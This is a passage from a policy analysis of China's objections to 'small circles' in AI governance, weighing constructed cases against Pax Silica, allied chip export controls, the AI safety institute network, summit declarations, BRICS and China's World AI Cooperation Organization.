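The Initiative's separate sentence on equal rights to AI rules out distinctions by size, strength or social system but does not mention groups. The Chinese text is firmer than the English, stating that all countries have these rights rather than that they "should have" them. The 2023 digital governance paper describes accessing and developing digital technologies as an "inalienable legitimate right" of all states, especially developing ones.

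This clause covers conduct that the sentence on groups does not. One state acting alone could violate it, and so could a large coalition that is open to new members. It does not mention malice, so good intentions are not an obvious defence. The right also extends beyond building and using the technology. At the end of the Initiative, China asks for equal rights, opportunities and *rules* in AI development and governance, and the 2026 chair's statement repeats all three. Ma added in 2025 that countries are entitled to contribute to decisions on an equal footing.

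It is less clear what the right requires of other states. It could be a freedom, meaning that nobody may stop a country from developing AI, or a claim on others, meaning that those with chips and models must supply them. If it is only a freedom, a government may refuse to sell its own chips but shouldn't press third countries to do the same. The Initiative's appeal to share knowledge and release technology as open source is closer to a claim on others. But China licenses exports of its own strategic materials, and the 2025 Action Plan covers only "non-sensitive" technology, so Beijing would have trouble defending a general duty to supply.

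### Five constructed cases

Some invented groups show where the readings differ.

1. A dozen democracies share methods and results for testing whether AI models are dangerous. They admit only democracies, set no binding standards and restrict no exports.
2. A group of allies agrees on which advanced chips its members will sell, and to which countries.
3. The two leading AI powers tell each other about serious accidents involving their AI systems.
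4. The leading AI states, China included, agree on limits for their own most capable models and leave everyone else free.
5. The same states agree to deny dangerous models, or the chips needed to train them, to all other countries.

The table shows whether China would have grounds to object.

| Case | Obstruction reading | Closed-membership reading | UN-only reading | Equal-rights clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
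| 1. Democracies share safety tests | No | Yes | No, unless the tests become rules | No |
| 2. Allies coordinate chip exports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Two powers exchange incident reports | No | Yes, if two states make a group | No | No |
| 4. Leading states limit their own models | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| 5. Leading states deny models or chips to others | Yes, unless this only prevents misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same exception |

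In the first case, China favours the activity itself. Its Action Plan, reprinted in *Contribution by China* (UNCTAD, 2025), encourages leading countries to build platforms on which states recognize each other's safety assessments. China could object only to the membership rule. In the English text of the Initiative, the purpose clause covers ideological lines as well as groups, so on the obstruction reading even a democracies-only rule is acceptable if it holds nobody back. That would change if members stopped buying AI products that had not been through one of the group's tests, because outsiders' companies would then lose customers.

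The third case shows that the closed-membership reading becomes implausible when applied strictly, because China would then have to oppose any private warning system between two governments. China has one with Russia for missile launches and cites it in the white paper as a way of building confidence. It also agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States after the two presidents met in May 2026, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Smaller countries might still complain of being left out, and they could quote Mao, who told journalists in June 2026 that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers" (China Daily, 2026).

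The fourth case best distinguishes the readings, because China is inside the group and nobody outside it loses access to anything. On the obstruction reading, China has nothing to oppose. The white paper also provides a Chinese precedent for the strongest restraining themselves first, since it gives the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. The equal-rights entry is doubtful because outsiders keep their freedom to develop AI but have no say in limits that may later become the world's standard. A government that took Ma's words about equal participation seriously could object to that.

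### When China is inside and others are not

For the fifth case, suppose that six governments, including those of China and the United States, control nearly all advanced chips and the strongest models. They agree not to sell the best chips outside the group, and not to release any model that could help someone design a virus or disable a power grid. They keep these chips and models for their own use, under shared safeguards.

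The group draws no ideological line, since a communist party governs one of its leading members. China has also lost its most personal grievance, because nobody is treating it as a threat or excluding it. But the Initiative opposes obstructing "other countries", which here means everyone outside the six. Before the agreement, a middle-income country with good engineers and a plan to train its own frontier model could at least try to buy the chips. Now it can't, and China's membership leaves it no freer than if the United States and its allies had imposed the same controls alone.

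Because the Chinese text includes the word "maliciously", China could argue that the six bear nobody ill will and so are not the kind of group the Initiative condemns. That argument does not help with the equal-rights clause, which has no such word and forbids distinctions by strength. The six have sorted countries almost exactly by strength and made unequal rules, with one set for those who hold the technology and another for those who don't. Jia told the Geneva meeting that countries have the right to choose AI products independently, but under this agreement some products would not be available.

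The best defense of the six is that preventing misuse is different from obstructing development. A right to develop AI need not include a right to a tool for designing viruses, just as a right to nuclear power doesn't include a right to nuclear weapons. An official defending the agreement could quote several Chinese statements in support. China's 2023 digital governance paper refers to the "peaceful use" of technologies, which implies some limit of this kind. In the Initiative, China asks countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals, and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. Zhang told the Security Council that misuse by terrorists would pose a significant threat to international peace, and wanted leading companies to avoid developing risky technologies with serious consequences. In 2026 Xi called for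 constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

These passages support some parts of the agreement better than others. The clause on terrorists is about people outside government, so it is a decent argument against publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download, but a weaker one for refusing that model to another country's health ministry under guard. The clause on major powers is about restraint in their own military conduct, which supports the limits in the fourth case more than the denial to others in the fifth. Withholding chips is even harder to justify, because the same chips can train a weather model or a weapon, and a great deal of harmless work would stop along with the dangerous kind.

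China has also objected when others made this sort of reply. The 2025 white paper criticizes a handful of countries for restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". It accepts nonproliferation as a goal and promises to balance it with peaceful use, so Beijing could say that the six had found the right balance and Washington had not, but outsiders would want to know why. A ban on a few specific models, with safe versions available to everyone, would be much easier to defend than a general refusal to sell chips.

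The nuclear comparison supports the six less than it first appears to. China supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it treats countries unequally, but nearly every state without nuclear weapons joined that treaty, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. In the fifth case, the countries outside the group have agreed to nothing, and the six have promised them nothing.

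## The American-led groupings the language is aimed at

Chinese officials seldom name the groups they condemn, but every likely target since 2022 has had the United States at its centre. Some of these groups coordinate what their members will sell to China, some try to make their members less dependent on Chinese minerals, and some compare methods for testing AI models.

### Allied controls on chips

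The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but it could not cut off the supply alone because the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron made machines that Chinese factories could buy instead of American ones. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan then required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Netherlands required them for some of ASML's machines from September. Neither country's rules named China.

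This is close to a supplier regime, although it has no treaty, secretariat or list of members, and each government applies its own law. An older body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. But it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the allies had good reason to act outside it.

Washington also uses its own law to make other suppliers comply with its controls, claiming authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. When it widened that claim in December 2024 to cover more chipmaking equipment, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not South Korea.

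The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted buyers in a similar way, giving close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and capping sales to most other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called Pax Silica a reversal of that approach because it offered partners access to American AI technology, so far without licensing requirements.

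The US commerce department brought back licensing requirements in November 2026, acting outside Pax Silica and without needing other countries' agreement. One requirement, in force from 19 November, concerns remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip can rent time on one in a foreign data centre and train its model over the internet. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for such chips. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) reported that another requirement applies to companies in five countries, including Singapore.

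China took the 2022 controls to the World Trade Organization that December, and the American government replied that the organization was the wrong place to settle national security questions. Both governments have largely repeated those positions since. In July 2026 the spokesperson Lin Jian told reporters that China opposes "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). Lin did not mention groups in that sentence, and neither did Guo when condemning the November rule.

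At the Security Council in 2023, Zhang had criticized exclusive clubs and obstruction together. In 2026, however, spokespeople seem to describe chip controls as something the United States does to other countries, and to reserve "small circles" for agreements that several governments have publicly signed. This distinction may be tactful, since it lets the Dutch and Japanese governments change course without admitting to anything. It is also reasonably accurate, because much of the pressure on China comes from American law and only part of it from an agreement among allies.

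### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and the members wanted to make their tests comparable. In a first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how much each team's setup affected the results.

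The network's members took on no binding duties. They didn't agree to restrict any exports, and the network cannot approve a product or keep it off the market. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

China was not a founding member, and there is no sign that it has joined since. It is harder to establish whether anyone invited it. When reporters asked about China two months before the launch, Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, left open which outside scientists might attend. After that, there seems to have been no public invitation and no public Chinese request to join. China also had no single national institute to send, which was a practical difficulty.

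Governments have good reason to keep the network small and admit only partners they trust, because testers who share methods for checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon also share some knowledge of how to get that help. But China is one of the two main producers of frontier models, so a common standard for testing them is less useful without it. Its absence matters less than it would for most technologies, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and foreign institutes can download and test those without permission.

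Chinese officials have apparently never singled the network out as a small circle. This fits the obstruction reading, since the network holds nobody back. But officials may have thought it too minor to attack, or hoped to work with it later, so their silence is only weak evidence for that reading.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. It has since produced three documents with different signatories, which news reports sometimes treat as one.

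| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Reliable supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and pro-growth policy |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Joint protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure |

The figures for the first two come from *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. It lists the first seven countries as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), however, counts eleven signatories at launch. *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists nine countries as forming the alliance, including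 the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Hudson Institute, the Emirates signed later, as the ninth member, after Qatar. The Netherlands joined only in June 2026. The longer lists probably mix early signatories with governments that attended the launch.

India signed in February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi. The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in June, when Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and others joined, along with the European Union.

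Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes Pax Silica as building supply chains for chips, minerals and energy that reduce the world's dependence on China. The Atlantic Council calls it a coalition of trusted partners "to compete with China". In June, a reporter asked a State Department representative about new American limits on foreigners' access to the AI company Anthropic's models. The representative told The National (2026) that the United States could pursue dominance in technology and guard its critical technologies at the same time, and that the coalition rested on exactly that understanding. The limits applied to "any foreign national", so citizens of Pax Silica countries lost access too.

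Still, the Declaration binds its members to very little. The European Commission confirmed that it is a political statement with no legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Members have not promised to stop buying from China or selling to it.

Projects may matter more than the text. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that covers American government, could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The department also invited bids of up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically,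 use AI to judge their risk and process qualifying cargo faster. A related scheme, Pax Pass, would help high-value AI supply-chain products move between countries, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

The cargo system shows how a club can disadvantage outsiders without forbidding anything. If shipments from trusted companies clear customs in hours and others wait for days, companies without trusted status lose business. Bureaucracy Times asked how such companies would be treated, and the State Department does not appear to have settled the question. National authorities would still make customs decisions, though, and the system may not be running yet.

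Some of the Chinese response to the June expansion came from state media. Tao's article quotes Ding Chun, director of the Center for European Studies at Fudan University, warning that Europe could face both American restrictions that apply outside the United States and pressure to buy more American products. This argument concerns Europe's interests and has little to do with China's right to develop AI. It also has supporters in Europe. France, one of the most vocal sceptics, described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. Elcano argues that the approach fits an American security strategy in which a fragmented Europe is easier to manage.

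### The AI Opportunity Partnership and the letter

At the June summit, governments also signed a statement on AI policy, which the State Department, Xinhua and various newspapers call a declaration, a statement or a partnership on "AI opportunity". Signatories commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF says the statement also covers expanding access to AI, encouraging its use and strengthening digital infrastructure.

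China could have agreed to much of the statement, since its own plans promise developing countries infrastructure and wider access to AI. It would be hard to argue that the statement obstructs anyone's development, and its 35 signatories are not a small group.

In August, news outlets reported that Washington intended to add a condition to the letter about "duplicative initiatives". According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the draft ruled out joining China's rival AI framework. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) similarly describes a choice between the American coalition and Beijing's.

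The reported phrase does not name an organization, but judging by the timing, the body was most likely the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement governments had signed in Shanghai only a month earlier. That would have put some countries in an awkward position, such as Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in late June and whose leader was at the Shanghai conference about three weeks later.

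It isn't clear whether Washington sent the letter. The August reports describe a draft and a plan, and no later account seems to confirm that the letter was delivered or that any signatory replied. A government may leak a draft to warn others without having to enforce it, so the reports could have served their purpose even if the letter was never sent.

Lin answered shrewdly on 19 August that countries may choose partners to suit their own conditions, a view most governments that deal with both powers would share. Xinhua reports that Lin also called for respect for every country's digital sovereignty and an end to the "zero-sum mentality".

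The principle is also awkward for China. If countries may choose their partners, then Japan and India may choose Pax Silica, and China has no obvious ground for objecting to their membership as such. One can reconcile Lin's answer with the complaint about small circles by distinguishing two senses of "exclusive", both of which the Chinese adjective *paitaxing* can cover. A private club is exclusive because it turns people away, while an exclusive contract stops a supplier from dealing with anyone else. Lin was objecting to the contractual kind, and the reported letter is the clearest example of it in American AI diplomacy.

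### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat Helberg had convened for Pax Silica's founders. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The State Department's release, as carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants", the same total as in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

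These are Pax Silica's first seven signatories plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The other countries that had joined by August were not among them.

The fullest account of the release is in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. The signatories agree to protect two broad categories of assets:

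- *Sensitive technologies* include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. Examples are those whose theft or acquisition by hostile actors could bring military or intelligence advantages, create "undue economic leverage" or endanger national and economic security.
- *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

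This definition is very broad. It would cover a chip design that could guide missiles, but its wording on economic leverage could also cover a refining process or factory technique with no military use, if a rival could gain commercial power from it. Chinese officials complain that Washington stretches national security too far, and they can cite this definition as a specific example.

The declaration proposes five working groups, which would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in major industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure ports and hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The signatories also call for firmer enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence or control". They call themselves "aligned partners" and the work a "shared endeavour".

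The signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or binding rules on exports to China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. Each government still decides for itself which technologies are sensitive and how strictly to protect them. Bureaucracy Times also notes that the declaration leaves implementation open and does not name China.

Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported European opposition to the plan. According to 凤凰网's summary of Financial Times reporting, some European Union members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. The newspaper still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week.

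None of them seems to have signed by early December. A Chinese state newspaper still referred to the United States and nine others on 24 November, and Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten in an article posted on 3 December, though the text is dated 17 November. One of them may have signed without announcing it. The Dutch decision matters most because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

Singapore's experience gives some idea of what membership brings. Its companies came under the American licence requirement a day after the country signed. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology. On 1 December Helberg said that the United States was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape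 standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). Membership may have got Singapore's officials a quicker hearing, although the country is a close partner of Washington and might have got one anyway.

### China's reply to the declaration

Mao's answer on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, did not name the declaration. After the meeting, state media did. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, written by staff reporters and published on 24 November, presented the ministry's words as a response to the agreement and translated the ministry's phrase as "exclusive blocs". The newspaper's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published the next day, was blunter. It accused the ten of "building an exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of blockading the AI supply chain.

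The longer commentary argues that AI depends on open-source developers, factories and markets in many countries, so cutting China out would raise costs and slow innovation for everyone, and would deprive other countries' companies of a large market. It also says that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries", and that a country with stronger technology has a greater responsibility to provide public goods, which comes close to saying that the leading countries owe others access.

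The point about costs is fair, and many Western economists would accept a version of it. But the reporters are inconsistent about how dangerous the declaration is. They quote Elcano's remark that the original Pax Silica text had no implementation mechanism, and call such principles "feeble". They also cite an Associated Press report that American controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow. If that is right, the American effort has obstructed China less than the word "blockading" suggests. Both views could be true if controls hurt now and encourage Chinese substitutes later, but the reporters do not argue this.

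It also cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that many middle powers are "joining everything" instead of taking sides on AI regulation. That finding is encouraging for China and suggests that a demand to leave "duplicative initiatives" would meet resistance.

American officials do not seem to have answered Mao directly. The closest they have come is Helberg's explanation to the Financial Times. He said the technology for designing chips, the machines for making them and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, so those countries have to treat their security as a shared responsibility. On this account, the group exists because the supply chain crosses borders, and its members are the governments that hold parts of it. The weakness is that China also holds some very large parts of the chain.

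### The partners' case

Chinese statements rarely address governments' own reasons for joining. The most concrete reason is dependence on Chinese minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. When it began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, foreign carmakers had to stop some production lines within weeks. According to the account on 凤凰网, the Financial Times treats reliance on China for rare earths as a main reason for the San Francisco Declaration.

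Coercion is a related worry. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine. A government with that experience may want other suppliers even if Chinese ones are cheaper. When India joined Pax Silica, Helberg rejected "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The San Francisco signatories also want to address "non-market" policies, a common American term for Chinese subsidies.

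The phrase about dependency could also describe China's situation with advanced chips. Chinese officials would say, with some justification, that Washington has used that dependency as a weapon since 2022. Neither government is likely to give up its advantage because the other complains.

American officials also argue that a chip sold to a civilian buyer in China may end up being used to train a military system, because Chinese companies and research institutes work with the armed forces under a policy known as military-civil fusion. If the harm would be grave enough, even a modest chance of this might justify refusing to sell.

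These arguments justify different measures. Worries about minerals and coercion are good reasons to open mines and refineries elsewhere, which takes only some customers and leverage from China. They do not justify withholding chips. The military argument justifies withholding at least the most powerful chips, but it has little to do with barley or ports. Pax Silica groups all of this under one name, which makes it easier for China to treat the whole initiative as containment.

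### How well the Chinese description fits

The charge of drawing ideological lines is the weakest. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, and Kazakhstan is not a liberal democracy. Members of Pax Silica share a willingness to work with Washington. The term "aligned partners" describes that accurately. This is a political line, but a communist government that distrusted Beijing could probably join. The chip controls do not divide countries by political system either, since Washington put licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies.

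"Closed" is only partly accurate. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months. In practice it is closed to China, because a group formed to reduce dependence on a country can't easily admit that country. The testing network has admitted fewer members, but its work would suit China much better.

The 2023 purpose clause is a better guide to the language's targets than either phrase, because its test is whether a group holds others back. The chip controls plainly hold China back. American officials give military reasons for the controls but intend China to have fewer advanced chips, which also slows civilian AI. No group is visible, however, since the allied understanding is unpublished and the United States alone issued the newest rules.

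Pax Silica, by contrast, has a name, a founders' retreat and a list of members, but so far its members have mainly agreed to build capacity and to consult. Building capacity, such as a refinery in Australia, does not stop a laboratory in Shanghai from training a model. The letter about "duplicative initiatives" would have obstructed China's diplomacy more than its technology. If China's objection is to being obstructed, the agreement that drew Mao's reply about small circles is a weaker example than the chip rule that Guo condemned the next day without using the phrase.

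Chinese officials could reasonably reply that the declaration is a first step. Its definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to support a common control list, and the signatories have already called for stronger domestic enforcement. If the working group on security and resilience drew up such a list and members applied it to China, Pax Silica would become a supplier regime, and the 2023 wording would fit it well. If the working groups instead focus on ports, investment and minerals, that wording will remain mostly an objection to who was included.

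## Groups that China has joined, led or declined

Since 2023, China has discussed AI with other governments in venues of almost every size. These have included meetings outside the United Nations, which the UN-only reading of its position would rule out, and invitation-only meetings, which the closed-membership reading would rule out. However, China has turned down some texts that dozens of other governments accepted.

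### The United Nations

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power they need to use AI. It passed by consensus, with United States support. China counts 143 co-sponsors, about three-quarters of the membership. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It calls on governments to provide an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which raises the subject of chip controls very mildly and without accusing anyone.

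In March 2024 China had already been one of more than 120 co-sponsors of an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, when American chip controls had been in force for well over a year. Neither that resolution nor China's is binding, so each government gave up little by supporting the other's. Still, Chinese diplomats were evidently willing to co-sponsor an American draft in a forum where every state has a seat.

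In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again by consensus, to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarize research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments, companies and researchers.

The UN panel has 40 members, so most countries have no national on it. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality. In February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted for the proposed members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat said that the panel exceeded the United Nations' mandate. Two of the members are Chinese and two are American. China has not complained about the panel's size, presumably because every state had a say in choosing its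 members.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Jia, the Chinese ambassador, spoke there that week about the United Nations as the main channel. This was an easy task because the rules call for the co-chairs to write a summary instead of having governments negotiate a text, so no government had to decide whether to sign one.

China's record at the United Nations fits all three readings of its objection, since none gives it a reason to oppose a body open to every state. The UN also suits China's interests, because developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly and many of them share China's complaints about access to technology, while the United States has fewer reliable votes there than at a summit of its allies. China's behaviour at invitation-only meetings is therefore better evidence of which reading is right.

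### Summits by invitation

The British government invited 27 other countries and the European Union to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 165 members of the United Nations did not attend. China, which had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier, sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

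Wu took the absent countries into account. According to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), the Chinese delegation asked for better representation of developing countries, and Wu spoke of an international mechanism with "universal participation". These requests concerned future arrangements, and China signed the declaration without waiting for them to be met.

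Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg Television that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". On the second day, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, met leading AI companies and agreed on plans for testing new models before release. Qin An, a security expert at a Chinese police law society, told Global Times that the like-minded countries were following Washington in forming a "small circle" of core allies against China.

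The same article quotes another Chinese academic, Li Zonghui, who predicted that people would look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance. The state newspaper thus carried praise for the part of the summit that included China while also applying the language of small circles to the part without it. Both men are commentators who did not speak for the government. Their reactions are at least consistent with China's official conduct, since its delegation signed what it was offered and does not seem to have formally protested about the rest.

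Seven other summits, or parts of summits, produced texts that China could in principle have signed. Three of the seven belong to a separate series on military AI, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Meeting | Text | Governments supporting it | Did China attend? | Did China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
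| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024, leaders' session | Seoul Declaration | 10 and the EU | No | No |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers' session | Ministerial Statement | 27 and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
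| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 (military) | Pathways to Action | 35 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90, counting some organizations | Yes | Yes |

Of these meetings, only the leaders' session in Seoul was clearly closed to China. The ten countries that took part were the same ten that had met the companies on the second day at Bletchley, and most of the founding members of the network of safety institutes later came from this group. China attended the ministers' session the next day but did not sign its statement. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the safety commitments that AI developers made at the summit.

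China does not appear to have given a public reason for any of its refusals. After the military summit in Seoul, a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that China had attended by invitation and would keep an open and constructive attitude, but did not explain the refusal. If Chinese officials had refused because they considered these gatherings exclusive, they would have had good reason to say so, and they could have used their existing phrase "small circles".

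China signed at Bletchley, where fewer than thirty countries took part, but refused to sign in A Coruña, where 85 took part, so exclusivity is a poor explanation for its refusal. It also did not object in principle to meeting outside the United Nations. In The Hague, its ambassador, Tan Jian, told other delegations that countries should work through the United Nations on military AI, but China then joined about 60 governments in endorsing the summit's own text.

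The texts' level of detail explains more of China's choices. The texts it signed are general statements of concern or hope, while most of those it refused came later in a series and asked for more practical steps. In Seoul, for instance, ministers agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and the military blueprint of that September went well beyond the call to action China had accepted the year before. Governments wary of limits on their own armed forces or companies often behave like this. The United States refused to sign in Paris and A Coruña, and few people would attribute that to opposition to small groups.

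Relations with the host may also have mattered. Both Seoul summits took place while South Korea's government was drawing closer to Washington and Tokyo, and China refused all the texts it was shown there. But it signed in New Delhi despite its rivalry with India, at the same summit where India joined Pax Silica. There are too few cases to separate the influence of the host from that of the texts' content.

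China has not endorsed some AI governance texts, including a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the United States published in 2023. More than fifty governments have endorsed the declaration, which is open to any state.

### BRICS

BRICS leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and by then it also included Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

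BRICS members decide by consensus which countries to invite, so any member can block a candidate, even one that supports the group's aims. More than twenty countries had applied by the 2023 Johannesburg summit, where the leaders invited six. Algeria, which had campaigned openly to join, was not invited. In 2024 the leaders created a second tier of "partner countries", which may attend some meetings but have less say than full members.

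BRICS is therefore a club, and a more selective one than Pax Silica has been so far. Chinese officials do not seem to find this awkward. At a news conference in June 2026, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, named BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic group, as platforms for practical work on AI. China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that he also said China "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models".

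Zhou could defend this if "small circles" means groups that obstruct other countries, because BRICS does not coordinate what its members export and its AI statement takes nothing away from Algeria or anyone else. There is no obvious defence if the term means groups with closed membership.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China designed its own organization to be easier to join. When the plan became public in July 2025, Ma Zhaoxu said membership would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi again welcomed all parties a month before the signing.

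Representatives of 29 countries signed the body's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. According to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes the body an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with its seat in Shanghai. It is to follow the purposes of the United Nations Charter, but it is not a United Nations agency. This is a serious difficulty for the UN-only reading, because China has founded a permanent body outside the United Nations to promote global AI governance.

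Joining has been simple so far. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July, several of them through their ambassadors in Beijing. It mentions no conditions for joining and no vote by the first 29 signatories, and at that stage there was no working council that could have voted.

The resulting membership is varied in some ways and narrow in others. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members:

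- 16 in Asia, among them Russia (which the list counts as Asian), Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Pakistan, Iran and Oman
- 13 in Africa, including South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria
- 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela
- 3 in Europe, namely Belarus, Serbia and Georgia

These countries include competitive democracies (Brazil and South Africa), communist states (Vietnam and Laos) and a monarchy (Oman), but not the United States, Japan, South Korea, India or any European Union country. China is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI. Thailand's leader came to the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list.

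The list has also nearly stopped growing. On 9 November 2026, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun put the total at 38, one more than in early August, and said China hoped more countries would join, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Governments that stay out may be waiting to see what the organization does, or worrying about how the United States would react. Either way, China has not excluded any country, and the narrow membership is mostly other governments' choice.

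China's terms for members are looser than those in the letter Washington reportedly drafted in August. Days after the signing, and a month before news of the letter, Chinese state television reported that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties. Kazakhstan can therefore belong to both this organization and Pax Silica, and it does. State television also said there would be no "unnecessary" constraints on members' own AI development, which leaves room for necessary ones that nobody has specified.

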